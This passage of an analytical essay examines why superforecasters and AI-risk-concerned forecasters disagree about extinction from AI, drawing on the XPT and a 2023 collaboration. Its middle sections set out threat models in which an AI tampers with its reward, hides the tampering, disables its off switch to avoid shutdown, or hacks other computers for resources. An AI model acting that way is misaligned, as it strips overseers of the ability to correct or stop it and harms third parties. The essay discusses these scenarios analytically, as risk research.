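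This is the clearest evidence in the survey that the skeptics missed something. The forecaster who had doubted that AI could grasp causality made the same omission. He described the dispute as being about the probabilities of a dozen steps to extinction, and Teshi would probably reply that these were the wrong steps.

There are two innocent explanations for the omission, though. First, the argument may have been less popular among concerned participants than its place on the list implies, since the researchers quote only one answer under the missing heading, Yael's "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", which means that survival requires several things to be true at once. Second, the survey asked for the other side's best arguments, not the ones it relies on most, so a skeptic could have heard this one many times and left it out because they thought it was weak.

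The same ambiguity may explain why skeptics attributed an argument for caution to the other side. Claire wrote that because nobody knows what AGI could do, people should plan for the absolute worst. This is a reason to prepare for AI risk, but not to think the risk is 25%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can fully accept the argument, and many skeptics did consider their own low forecasts worryingly high. They may have picked the argument for concern that they found most convincing, although the exercise was meant to test whether they understood why other people's forecasts were so much higher.

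### How much the comparison can show

Rosenberg and colleagues themselves judged whether the two versions matched. Nobody scored the answers blind, and they set no standard in advance for what would count as a failure. They also had a stake in the outcome, because their institute had run the XPT and critics were explaining away its main result as a misunderstanding. I don't mean that they slanted the result, and they print many of the answers, so readers can check.

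The printed answers support a more modest conclusion than the headings do. The answers stating the concerned side's case come from nine of the eleven skeptics, all but Dean and Gus. Among those nine, only Blake and Eve mention instrumental convergence, and only Ash, Kim and Ike mention the difficulty of alignment. So no quoted skeptic gives both points, although the argument needs them together. An AI with the wrong goals is much less dangerous if it has no tendency to seek power, and a power-seeking AI is less of a worry if its goals are what people wanted. The skeptics as a group had all the parts of the argument, but the survey doesn't show that any one of them could combine them.

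The concerned participants would hardly have done better by this standard. Ume is the only one quoted on both points. The survey asked for three good arguments, so nobody on either side had a reason to write out the whole case.

The answers also vary a lot in what they reveal. Eve wrote that instrumental convergence is possible, perhaps likely, under certain preconditions. This shows that Eve had come across the term and gave the idea some weight, but not that Eve could explain it. On incentives, Kim wrote that even if people could deploy AGI safely, they won't, which a concerned participant might easily have written. Blake went further and wrote in character, complaining of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" about instrumental convergence.

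Flint would probably have had more trouble in a blind test. Flint wrote that, in the concerned view, AIs will almost certainly attain "super-sentience" before 2100 and leave people at the mercy of an entity that might eliminate them willfully or by accident. A concerned judge would probably spot the word "super-sentience" immediately, since the argument doesn't require AI to be sentient. Flint may just have used the word loosely. Gus also wrote about sentience, but explained that one might just call it "independent agency", which is much closer to what the argument requires.

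Even a perfect score would have been weak evidence of how well superforecasters in the XPT understood the argument. Nobody gave the skeptics the survey before they did the reading, so their answers can't show what they knew in 2022. The organisers had also chosen these skeptics for their good rationales, and the other superforecasters in the XPT, about eighty of them, may have understood the argument less well. The survey can show that some superforecasters kept very low forecasts after learning to name most of the other side's main points, which is enough to refute the claim that only people ignorant of the argument could hold such forecasts.

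Early in their report, Rosenberg and colleagues say they have "moderate" evidence against the idea that the two groups disagree because they don't understand each other, but in the conclusion they call the evidence "strong". "Moderate" seems the better word, since they also allow that some participants may still have misunderstood one another, or that there may be a deeper level of understanding than the ability to summarise.

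The written objections may be better evidence of understanding than the survey. Most fell into four groups: whether AI will develop far enough in time, how common dangerous goals will be, whether killing everyone will stay hard, and whether people will respond adequately. Each bears on at least one premise of the argument. Some skeptics also showed that they knew the case for concern and who was making it. James, for example, remarked that it was "interesting (and perhaps unwise)" to be more confident than AI safety researchers that those researchers would make progress.

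### Satisfaction and complaints

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but not whether the other group had understood them. Seven of the eleven skeptics said they were satisfied or very satisfied, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. In further comments, some participants complained that the other group misunderstood their arguments or relied on factual mistakes.

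The ratings are weak evidence either way. Participants could be satisfied with opponents just for being polite and prompt, and the skeptics tended to meet deadlines and answer emails. They could also be frustrated by opponents who understood everything but wouldn't change their minds. The complaints are stronger evidence, because people usually notice quickly when someone misstates their view. But people also tend to think that anyone who remains unconvinced must have missed the point, and Rosenberg and colleagues don't say how many participants complained or from which side.

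### Blake and Wesley's call

Rosenberg and colleagues also print part of a call between Blake, a skeptic, and Wesley, a concerned participant. The excerpt shows what understanding the other side might require beyond listing its arguments well.

To find out where Blake's forecast of about one in a thousand came from, Wesley asked Blake to imagine that an alien species much smarter than humans appeared on Earth and wanted something different, perhaps an atmosphere without oxygen. If Blake would expect humans to die out, they disagreed only about whether AI would be like the aliens. If not, they disagreed about how hard humans are to kill. Wesley also asked whether Blake expected very capable AI to turn out fine or not to arrive this century. Blake didn't rule out either.

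Blake clearly knew the subject, and brought up a debate between the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell about whether adding safeguards to existing kinds of system would be enough to handle instrumental convergence, or whether developers needed to build different systems. When Wesley asked for Blake's own view, Blake answered that current safeguards didn't look sufficient at a glance and that people might not invent better ones in time, and admitted that this "may seem inconsistent with my forecast". Wesley agreed that it did.

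The two positions are consistent only if the other steps toward catastrophe are very unlikely. If the safeguards had an even chance of failing, for example, those steps would need a combined probability of about one in 500. As a possible explanation, the moderator suggested that Blake thought the world was so complicated that most of the probability lay in possibilities nobody had thought of. "Maybe that's a fair characterization," Blake said. Wesley then asked why humans should end up fine in 99% of the futures nobody had foreseen, and they ran out of time soon afterwards.

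Blake understood the case for concern well enough to concede several of its points. But Blake had trouble explaining the low estimate, and the moderator had to offer an explanation. The call doesn't show whether the estimate had little basis or whether Blake had a sound general caution that was difficult to put into words.

Wesley's understanding looks no better, despite a fair summary of skeptical arguments in the final survey, including how hard it would be to kill literally everyone. On the call, Wesley couldn't see how anyone got from Blake's beliefs to one in a thousand, and said so repeatedly.

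### What follows from the lack of movement

The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the disagreement isn't due to differences in access to information or a lack of exposure to other views, because the collaboration would otherwise have changed people's views much more. He is right about exposure, but his reasoning is weaker support for the idea that people understood the other side's arguments, since someone can read an argument for weeks and still mistake it for a claim about a chain of twelve unlikely events.

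One reader of the institute's post drew the stronger conclusion that an argument's failure to persuade smart people with good predictive records is an extremely strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. The reader would have felt quite differently if the superforecasters had raised their estimates to 1 or 2%. The reader's conclusion has some force because the skeptics had time, reading, access to experts and repeated conversations with people chosen for their ability to explain the case.

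But the skeptics' arguments also failed to persuade most of the concerned participants, some of whom had good forecasting records too. If failing to persuade good forecasters counts against an argument, it counts against the skeptics' arguments too, though perhaps less, since the concerned side had fewer proven forecasters and spent less time on the project. The reader also thought that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. That could explain why concerned participants stayed worried, but not why the skeptics didn't change their minds.

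## The objection that AI would have no reason to harm people

XPT teams discussed mostly whether AI would become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and how it could do so, and less why it would. Participants in the 2023 collaboration talked about motive much more, and Rosenberg and colleagues think a significant amount of the disagreement comes from different views about how likely a capable AI is to develop dangerous goals.

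A survey of the participants supports them. It asked for the probability that humans go extinct by 2100 from each of three causes.

| Cause of extinction | Concerned median | Skeptic median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI kills everyone unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People use AI to kill everyone | 0.5% | 0.03% | about 17 |

The two sides' estimates differ about 17-fold for people using AI to kill everyone, and several hundredfold for an AI doing so from its own motives or by accident. The difficulty of killing everyone can't fully explain this contrast, since it should lower the skeptics' estimates for all three causes. The comparison is rough, though, because concerned participants may think that an AI acting alone would be far more capable than people using one. The survey also treated the causes as mutually exclusive, so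 anyone who expected AI to act first had less probability left for misuse.

### Versions of the objection

One XPT team asked, "What incentives would an AI have in taking action against human beings?" The team thought it unlikely that all AIs would have ill intent. It suggested that AIs might see people as ants, a nuisance but easy to deal with, and that an AI that did get involved in human affairs would probably try to control people rather than destroy them, since they could be useful to it. Someone on the team also asked why AI would compete for the Earth's resources when space has far more, and machines might have a natural advantage there.

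The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration had similar doubts. Claire thought it "*just* as possible/probable" that AI would become benevolent as malevolent. Ike saw no convincing argument that AI would decide that "the elimination or even subjugation of nearly all humans is a worthwhile goal". Gus imagined a silicon life form that didn't care about people and was happy to spend all its time on pure mathematics. Eve wrote that language models are "models of language, not digital hyperhumanoid Machiavellis working to their own end".

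These remarks contain three different claims. Eve suggests that AI will have no goals of its own, Claire that it could have goals without being malicious, and Gus that it could pursue its goals without harming anyone. A forecaster might believe all three, but the usual argument for AI risk has a different answer to each.

### AI without goals

If AI never has goals, it can't have the wrong ones (premise 2) or seek power to achieve them (premise 3). So this objection is a direct challenge to the argument, although people could still misuse AI or cause an accident with it.

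Part of the dispute is about what counts as a goal. A chess program has no desires, but its opponent does best to assume that it is trying to win. The argument for AI risk only requires a system to have goals in this sense, meaning that it chooses actions that lead to some result and chooses different ones if something blocks the first. A forecaster might reply that a model that predicts text doesn't do even this. That is a reasonable description of a bare language model, but not of an agent that a developer has built from one to carry out long tasks.

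Few forecasters claimed outright that AI will never have goals. Some skeptics gave weight to the possibility that AI will remain more like a tool than an agent, with effects comparable to the internet's. Gus thought independent agency would require new conceptual breakthroughs, which is mostly a claim about how soon AI will have it.

The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Good Judgment didn't, as a group, take this view either. Carlsmith's premises are about systems that can plan and that understand their situation, so someone who expects AI to have no goals should give the early premises low probabilities. The superforecasters gave those premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did.

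| Carlsmith's premise, given the ones before it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage | 65% | 25% |

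Multiplying the probabilities for the first three premises gives about 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith. Including the fourth gives about 10% and 14%. Multiplying a group's combined forecasts is crude, and the superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, several times the product of their six separate answers. But the comparison suggests that they and Carlsmith mostly agreed about how likely AI is to have harmful goals and act on them. They disagreed far more about whether such systems would go on to disempower humanity, which the superforecasters put at 5% and Carlsmith at 40%. A few reviewers may have rejected the idea of AI with goals without this showing in the combined forecast, but that doesn't explain the group's low overall estimate.

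### Goals without malice

The claim that AI won't be malicious is the clearest case of an objection that misses the argument. It could be true without making any of the argument's premises less likely, because none of them involves malice. A company that drains a marsh to build houses can kill the frogs there without hating them. One XPT team made the same point with an example of an AI that removed oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding around the world, without considering the effect on living things.

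Claire's claim that benevolence is as likely as malevolence also doesn't support a low forecast. If those were the only two possibilities, malevolence would have a probability of 50%, which would be alarming. Claire probably meant that there are many possibilities in between, but then the danger depends on what an AI in that range would do. Claire's first forecast of existential catastrophe was one in a billion, so almost all of that confidence must have come from other considerations.

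Another problem with the XPT team's remark that not all AIs would have ill intent is that the argument needs only some AI systems to be dangerous. But the team had also considered indifference, when it compared people to ants. By predicting that AI would control people rather than destroy them, the team supported a low probability of extinction but conceded much of the rest of the argument. If machines controlled everyone and kept them alive for their usefulness, humanity would have lost control of its future, one of the two endings in premise 5.

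Flint also considered indifference, and argued that extinction requires either an AI so mindless that it destroys nearly everything to reuse the atoms, or one relentlessly determined to wipe out humans. Gus similarly complained that the arguments for extinction seem to imply a stupid superintelligence. People who are worried about AI would object to "mindless" and "stupid". They think a system could understand that people want to live and still pursue other goals, because understanding what others want doesn't mean sharing their aims. A tobacco executive, for example, can know more than most doctors about how cigarettes kill and still sell them. Flint and Gus had encountered the argument but misstated one part of it, the relation between intelligence and goals.

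Concerned participants sometimes simplify their own position too. Xander quoted a well-known line that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else. This makes extinction sound like a side effect, but the median concerned participant in the survey thought AI was four times as likely to kill everyone intentionally as unintentionally. An AI could kill people intentionally without hating them, just as a farmer can poison rats without hating them. Vincent, a concerned participant, expected that an early AI able to kill most people would still see humanity as a threat and would destroy humanity's centres of power to prevent retaliation, without wanting to kill everyone.

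Gus's reply that an indifferent AI would leave people alone answers only part of the argument. The reply holds only if people would also pose no threat to the AI and have nothing it could use.

### How a system might come to resist correction

The XPT rationales include a step-by-step argument for why a system without malice might act against people, much of it supplied by one team's AI expert. The argument concerns reward, the score developers use in training to strengthen some behaviours and weaken others.

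1. A system aims to get as much reward as possible.
2. In most plausible situations, tampering with whatever provides the reward costs less than earning it in the way developers expected.
3. If people notice the tampering, they will probably want to change the system's programming or shut it down.
4. A capable system would know this.
5. The only way for it to protect its reward is to stop people from changing it or shutting it down.
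6. Stopping them would probably be catastrophic for humanity.

The team gave this as a reason to expect a catastrophe, though not specifically extinction. Elsewhere in its rationale, the team went further and suggested that a system that kept increasing its reward would need more and more computing power, and might eventually turn all available matter into computers.

No step in the argument requires the AI system to dislike anyone, so it is an answer to the other XPT team's question about incentives. Some XPT forecasters had access to this reply because it appeared in their team's summary, but it is unknown how many of the others read it.

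Several steps are open to challenge, though. Step 1 assumes that a system trained with reward will aim at reward. The system might instead aim at the things that earned it reward in training. A child whose parents praised her cakes may grow up to love baking and no longer care about praise. If AI systems develop in the same way, tampering with the score would get them nothing they want. They might still have unintended goals, but this route to conflict wouldn't apply.

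Step 5 is also too strong. A system could hide the tampering, or tamper too little for anyone to think it worth correcting. Dean, a skeptic, thought that deception uses up resources and makes a system's behaviour more complicated, so a deceptive system would probably perform worse than an honest one. His example was programs that learn to play the video game Mario and sometimes keep the character standing still, because that is the easiest way to satisfy a badly designed score. These programs also pursue the wrong thing, but they are useless rather than dangerous.

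Whether step 6 follows depends on how capable the system is and how well people respond.

### Goals that leave people alone

Gus's claim that AI could pursue goals without harming anyone is much harder to answer than the claim about malice. Gus is disputing premise 3, or at least the step from it to a conflict.

The simplest of the skeptics' several reasons for thinking AI would have no motive to harm people is that the set of possible goals is enormous and only a few of them are about killing people. Concerned forecasters reply that what matters is how many goals would be easier to achieve with more resources and no interference, not how many mention people. Gus had followed this reasoning and still put the probability that a sentient AI would seek extinction at 15%, which he thought a few other skeptics would consider high. Compared with certainty that AI would seek extinction, his estimate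 lowers the final probability by a factor of less than seven. At the end of the project, the median concerned forecast was 167 times the median skeptic's. For a skeptic like Gus, most of that difference has to come from other premises.

Blake argued that AI would have no reason to hunt down every human, just as nobody in their right mind would try to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Ike agreed that an AI so much more powerful than people would have no need to, but pointed out that humans have driven many species extinct without intending to, which is the usual reply to Blake's argument. The record of human behaviour doesn't clearly favour either side. Large mammals disappeared from most continents after humans arrived, but plenty of other species survived. One concerned participant lowered their forecast during the project after learning more about how often species had died out since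 humans appeared.

Kim, another skeptic, argued that the more powerful an AI is, the less it needs to exterminate people, and the less powerful it is, the more likely it is to fail if it tries. If this is right, no AI would have both the motive and the ability. Concerned participants would reply that there may be an intermediate period when an AI could defeat humanity but would still be safer without it. Pascal, for instance, expected a system that could kill most people to wait until it was sure of killing everyone. The threat motive therefore applies only if such a period exists. Kim's argument has less force against the resource motive, which doesn't disappear as AI gets stronger.

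Xander made a similar argument about timing in reply to the idea that AI would look for resources in space. An AI would be shortest of resources at the start of its expansion, and the Earth's are the closest, so Xander saw no reason for it to leave them to humans then. But this assumed that killing more than 90% of people would be easy. If it were hard, an AI might do better by trading with people, which Xander acknowledged as a way to get some of the Earth's resources.

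Several arguments therefore depend on how much effort harming people would take, and participants on both sides recognised this in one exchange. Flint had argued that extinction would require an AI to see people as worth the maximum effort to destroy. Pascal asked whether it would matter if an AI could do it with less than 0.1% of its resources, and Flint said that it would. Claire compared people to ants, which humans mostly leave alone, and thought that humans might get rid of them if it took so few resources. Pascal said that being convinced it would always be difficult would change Pascal's own forecast. How hard it is to kill everyone therefore affects an AI's motive as well as its chance of success, because people and machines do many things only when they take little effort.

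Flint and Claire's disagreement here is informed, though Claire's remark about malevolence wasn't, because they named a fact that would change their minds and that matters to the argument.

### Limited goals and open-ended ones

A more technical version of the objection is that the only goals that would lead to conflict are unusual ones, which have no natural end and which the system pursues over a long period.

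Suppose a system's only goal is to deliver a report by noon, and there is a 99% chance that nobody interrupts it. Disabling its off switch would raise its chance of finishing to 99.9%, but there is a 2% chance that someone would notice and cancel the task. Its overall chance of success would then be 0.98 × 0.999, or about 97.9%, so it does better to leave the switch alone. Now suppose its goal is to keep producing reports for as long as possible, and there is a 1% chance each day that someone switches it off. It can expect to run for about 100 days. If disabling the switch cuts the daily risk to 0.01%, it can expect to run for about 10,000 days, or 9,800 after allowing for the 2% chance of being caught, so this goal gives it a strong reason to disable the switch.

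The argument based on reward works best for a system that cares about reward beyond its current task, because a system that cares only about its score on that task has little to protect once the task ends.

Stella, a concerned participant, replied first that limited goals can still give a system reasons to seek power, and that it is quite hard to design a setup in which they don't. In the example above, even the system that only has to finish by noon does slightly better by disabling the switch if nobody is likely to notice. Its good behaviour depends on the risk of being caught, not on its limited goal. Her second reply was that somebody will eventually build a highly intelligent system with an unlimited goal. A system that is safe because it can't do much wouldn't be able to stop it.

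Stella's second reply is plausible, but it changes the argument from the claim that AI systems will tend to be dangerous to the claim that one of them will be, and that the others and their owners will fail to contain it. A skeptic can accept that one system will be dangerous and still doubt that containment will fail.

Participants also argued about whether the mathematics supports the worry. Someone had posted a piece suggesting that realistic regularisation, the limits developers put on training to discourage extreme solutions, makes instrumental convergence irrelevant. Wesley cited a paper and said its results still hold for several realistic kinds of limit, including rewards that stop increasing past a certain point and agents with limited ability to optimise. Dean replied that the paper was an intensified version of an old thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips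 turns the world into paperclips, and that a general AI would have more intricate goals.

Wesley then asked whether Dean agreed that the story in another paper, by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, was significantly different. Dean agreed that the paper didn't focus on narrow systems like the paperclip maker, but still thought it failed to connect the separate problems it described and gave no evidence of actual behaviour. Dean dropped only the part of the objection that the reply had answered, which is what informed disagreement looks like, and the request for evidence was fair in 2023.

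Dean also expected general intelligence to come from models trained on human data, which would pick up human goals and values along the way. Another skeptic agreed with much of the case for concern, and would be very surprised if a vastly superintelligent AI did *not* take power, but likewise expected its values to be at least somewhat favourable to humans because it would have grown up among them. Stella replied that a system can imitate people's behaviour without sharing what produces it. Someone who is good at predicting what an animal will do doesn't usually think like the animal. A system that imitates people well in training might do something quite different in a new situation. Both positions are reasonable guesses about premise 2, and neither side misunderstood the other.

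### Evidence that could move the skeptics

Rosenberg and colleagues found that skeptics generally wanted real examples before they worried about AI's goals, but not every example would have persuaded them. One proposed crux was whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples, in different domains, of AI models seeking the kinds of means that instrumental convergence predicts. The median concerned participant thought this 65% likely by 2030 and the median skeptic 14%, but neither would have changed their forecast of existential catastrophe if it happened. Ume, a concerned participant, thought such behaviour was easy to demonstrate. Gus thought it would only make people less willing to trust AI to act on its own.

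Skeptics gave more weight to a question about what AI systems can do. Participants forecast whether METR, which assesses whether advanced AI systems could be dangerous, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best systems could plan how to copy themselves without human help, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median skeptic thought this 1% likely, against 25% for the median concerned participant, but would have raised their forecast of existential catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1% if it happened. This increase may not be robust, because when participants gave quick answers to nearly the same question, the skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe was 0.25% if it happened and 0.15% if it didn't.

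James, the only skeptic who doubted that these abilities were very likely to be dangerous, pointed out that a positive answer wouldn't require the AI to harm anyone, by accident or on purpose. This is a fair point about motive, because a system might be able to avoid being switched off but have no reason to. Defenders of the argument would reply that instrumental convergence would give it a reason, but that is the claim in dispute. Testing a system's abilities can show that it would be dangerous if it sought power, but not whether it would seek power.

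Even an example of harmful behaviour might not change a skeptic's mind much. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to finish a long calculation by Friday, and the agent breaks into another company's computers because its own are too slow. The agent has a goal in the sense the argument needs, and it harms the other company without ill will. A real case like this would be strong evidence against the claim that AI won't have goals, and would show why the claim about malice is beside the point.

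It would also give some support to both sides of the dispute about limited goals. The agent does harm even though its calculation ends on Friday, so a system wouldn't need an open-ended goal to be dangerous. But finishing a calculation doesn't require killing anyone. A skeptic could reasonably say that AI with narrow goals would be expected to behave this way, and that extinction would need a much more ambitious goal and the ability to achieve it.

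Another of the 2023 cruxes suggests how much an event like this should change a skeptic's forecast. The question was whether, by 2030, developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million to develop, after it had shown power-seeking behaviour. Qualifying behaviour included hacking without human direction, so the imaginary agent's break-in would count if the system had cost enough and its developers then tried to shut it down. The median skeptic thought a positive answer only 5% likely, and nine of the eleven said it would make them more worried. But it would have raised the median skeptic's forecast of existential catastrophe only from 0.12% to 0.20%. Someone who gave those answers could see AI do harm without ill will, raise their forecast by as much as they said they would, and still think existential catastrophe very unlikely.

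## The objection that AI progress is overstated

Some XPT forecasters gave AI extinction a low probability because they doubted that AI would become powerful enough to cause it this century. They were disputing premise 1, not misunderstanding the argument. They may still be wrong about AI, and events since 2022 have already tested some of their factual claims.

### What the XPT teams wrote

Some forecasters criticised the record of people who predict AGI. One team cited "previous bold claims on impending AGI" that had come to nothing, and gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an example. Another wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had erred towards extreme optimism, and that their forecasts should be taken "with a grain of salt, as should all expert forecasts". Some forecasters argued that the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI pessimist, should not get much weight because he was extremely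 confident and had often been wrong.

Other forecasters doubted that current methods would lead to AGI. One called current research "a dead end for AGI" and thought the field needed something better than deep learning, the method behind nearly all recent AI, which trains large artificial neural networks on huge amounts of data. A team expected AGI to need at least one more paradigm shift, and probably a few, and said breakthroughs are extremely hard to predict. Some thought developers would first have to understand human thinking much better.

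A superforecaster can ask how often predictions of AGI have come true without knowing any machine learning, but judging whether deep learning is a dead end requires that knowledge, and few participants had much of it. The teams mostly relied on the fact that many experts thought deep learning was a dead end.

Neither argument gives much support to a low forecast for 2100. That date was 78 years away when the forecasts were made, and deep learning went from a minority interest to the dominant approach in about ten. If the timing of the next breakthrough is unpredictable, nobody can be confident that it will take until the next century. The superforecasters as a group put the probability of AGI by 2100 at roughly 80%, so they weren't confident of that either. The objection had much more influence on their short-range forecasts. They gave a 1% probability that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that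 AGI exists, while the domain experts gave 9%.

### A warning that one team noticed

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, had already checked whether forecasters overestimated AI progress. In mid-2021 he ran a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted AI systems' scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the forecasters underestimated progress, and did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023.

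In its rationale, one XPT team cited the contest's first results, noting that forecasters had predicted too little progress on most benchmarks and too much on the only one related to safety. Another team observed that AI was often ahead of expert predictions in particular fields. Some teams wrote that forecasts about AI err on the side of optimism. They were right about Kurzweil but out of date about near-term progress, and other teams' notes already contained the evidence.

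Sources disagree about whether experts did better. *The AI Risk Spectrum* claims that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the superforecasters missed by the widest margin and kept underestimating progress in the second year, while machine-learning researchers improved. Both accounts could be partly right if they describe different years or different experts. Either way, superforecasters could have learned early that their usual caution was producing errors in this field, but they seem to have been slow to do so.

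### The questions that have resolved

The Forecasting Research Institute published its review of the XPT's accuracy in September 2025, using the 38 questions with outcomes known by the middle of that year. The questions covered AI, biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The researchers compared superforecasters, experts answering questions in their own fields, and educated members of the public. They also tested two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that always predicts the current trend will continue.

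The most and least accurate groups in the XPT were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual superforecasters and experts didn't beat either simple rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

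The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The hype objection is close to a forecast that nothing much will change, which was a good guess on most of the 38 questions but a bad one on AI, especially for superforecasters.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
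| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were surprised too, but less so. The Olympiad result was 3.7 times as likely on their forecast as on the superforecasters', and the other three results were between 2 and 3.5 times as likely. The four results aren't independent, because advances in the same kind of system produced all of them, so a forecaster who underestimated language models would have been wrong on all four. The combined ratio is therefore much closer to 4 than to about 65, the product of the four ratios. A ratio of 65 would have been strong evidence that the experts had the better picture of AI progress.

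The superforecasters' caution served them better on hydrogen and carbon capture than on AI. Both groups were too optimistic about these technologies, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Forecasters who distrusted enthusiasts in general would have been more accurate about hydrogen and less accurate about AI, which probably helps explain why the two groups were equally accurate overall.

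Early results also shouldn't be given too much weight, because a prediction that something will take decades can fail within a few years, whereas a prediction that it will come soon can't fail until its date has passed. Predictions of AGI by 2030 can't have failed yet. The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, and the results may be less favorable to the people who made those predictions.

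The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their forecasts of any of the risks by 2100. If the worried participants had simply been better informed, they should have scored higher on accuracy. But these scores mix questions about AI with questions about hydrogen and nuclear weapons. Someone could be right about language models, wrong about hydrogen, and end up with an average score, so accuracy on the AI questions alone would be a better test.

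### Where forecasts stood in 2026

By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts did on every question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an April and May 2026 survey of the institute's monthly panel, which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

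The institute also asked about AGI, which it defined strictly as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

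Superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's overall importance more than experts had. The panel twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among superforecasters who answered both times, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in about nine months. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Most people in both groups changed their ratings little, so the rise was a gradual shift by a minority.

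Even these newer forecasts have sometimes underestimated progress. In late 2025 the median expert on the panel predicted that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. One reader replied that the jump was smaller than it looked. The section had 15 problems, and four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them, while GPT-5.2 solved five.

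The same pattern appeared in the survey of April and May 2026. METR measures the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% success. This stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median superforecaster expected it to reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the outcomes and finds them roughly right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents seem to have based their forecasts on how hard the test looked instead of how fast scores were rising, an easy mistake to make about the Olympiad too.

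Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports on a survey about a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with a score superforecasters set in 2024. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat that score by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Some superforecasters argued that a win would mean less than it seemed to, because many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where AI has better access to information, and because developers enter so many systems that one may eventually win by chance.

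Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in these doubts, but they aren't silly. In July 2026 the institute claimed that AI had reached parity with superforecasters on the benchmark. Dominus (2026) replied in *The copier line* that, after allowing for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters tested had beaten the market price supplied with the questions. Astral Codex Ten, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions and asks how far this success extends to other kinds. Superforecasters who expected an early win and explained why it might mislead made a much better-informed hype objection than the one in the 2022 rationales.

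### How much of the gap depends on pace

If superforecasters gave low probabilities of extinction mainly because they expected slow progress, assuming fast progress should bring them close to the experts. In the survey after the XPT, assuming AGI by 2070 narrowed the gap between the two groups only from about ninefold to sixfold. The survey also asked about extinction by 2200, and about "transformative AI" by 2070, meaning AI that makes world output in some year at least 15% higher than in any earlier year.

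| Assumption and date | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption, extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| AGI by 2070, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Transformative AI by 2070, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| AGI by 2070, extinction by 2200 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Transformative AI by 2070, extinction by 2200 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The assumption of AGI closed so little of the gap because it raised the estimates of both experts and superforecasters. A superforecaster who became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070 would still put the risk at 1%, half the experts' estimate without that assumption.

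Extending the date to 2200 makes a much bigger difference. The experts' estimate given AGI rises only from 6% to 7%, so they think that if AGI kills everyone, it will probably do so within a few decades. The superforecasters' estimate triples, so most of the danger they see comes after 2100, at least thirty years after the assumed arrival of AGI. This suggests that the important disagreement about speed is over how quickly things happen once AGI exists, and that the record of failed AGI predictions has no bearing on it.

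Because the conditional questions didn't name AI as the cause, some of the increase in the superforecasters' estimates might reflect the extra time in which engineered diseases or nuclear war could occur. But the experts' estimates covered the same extra century and barely changed.

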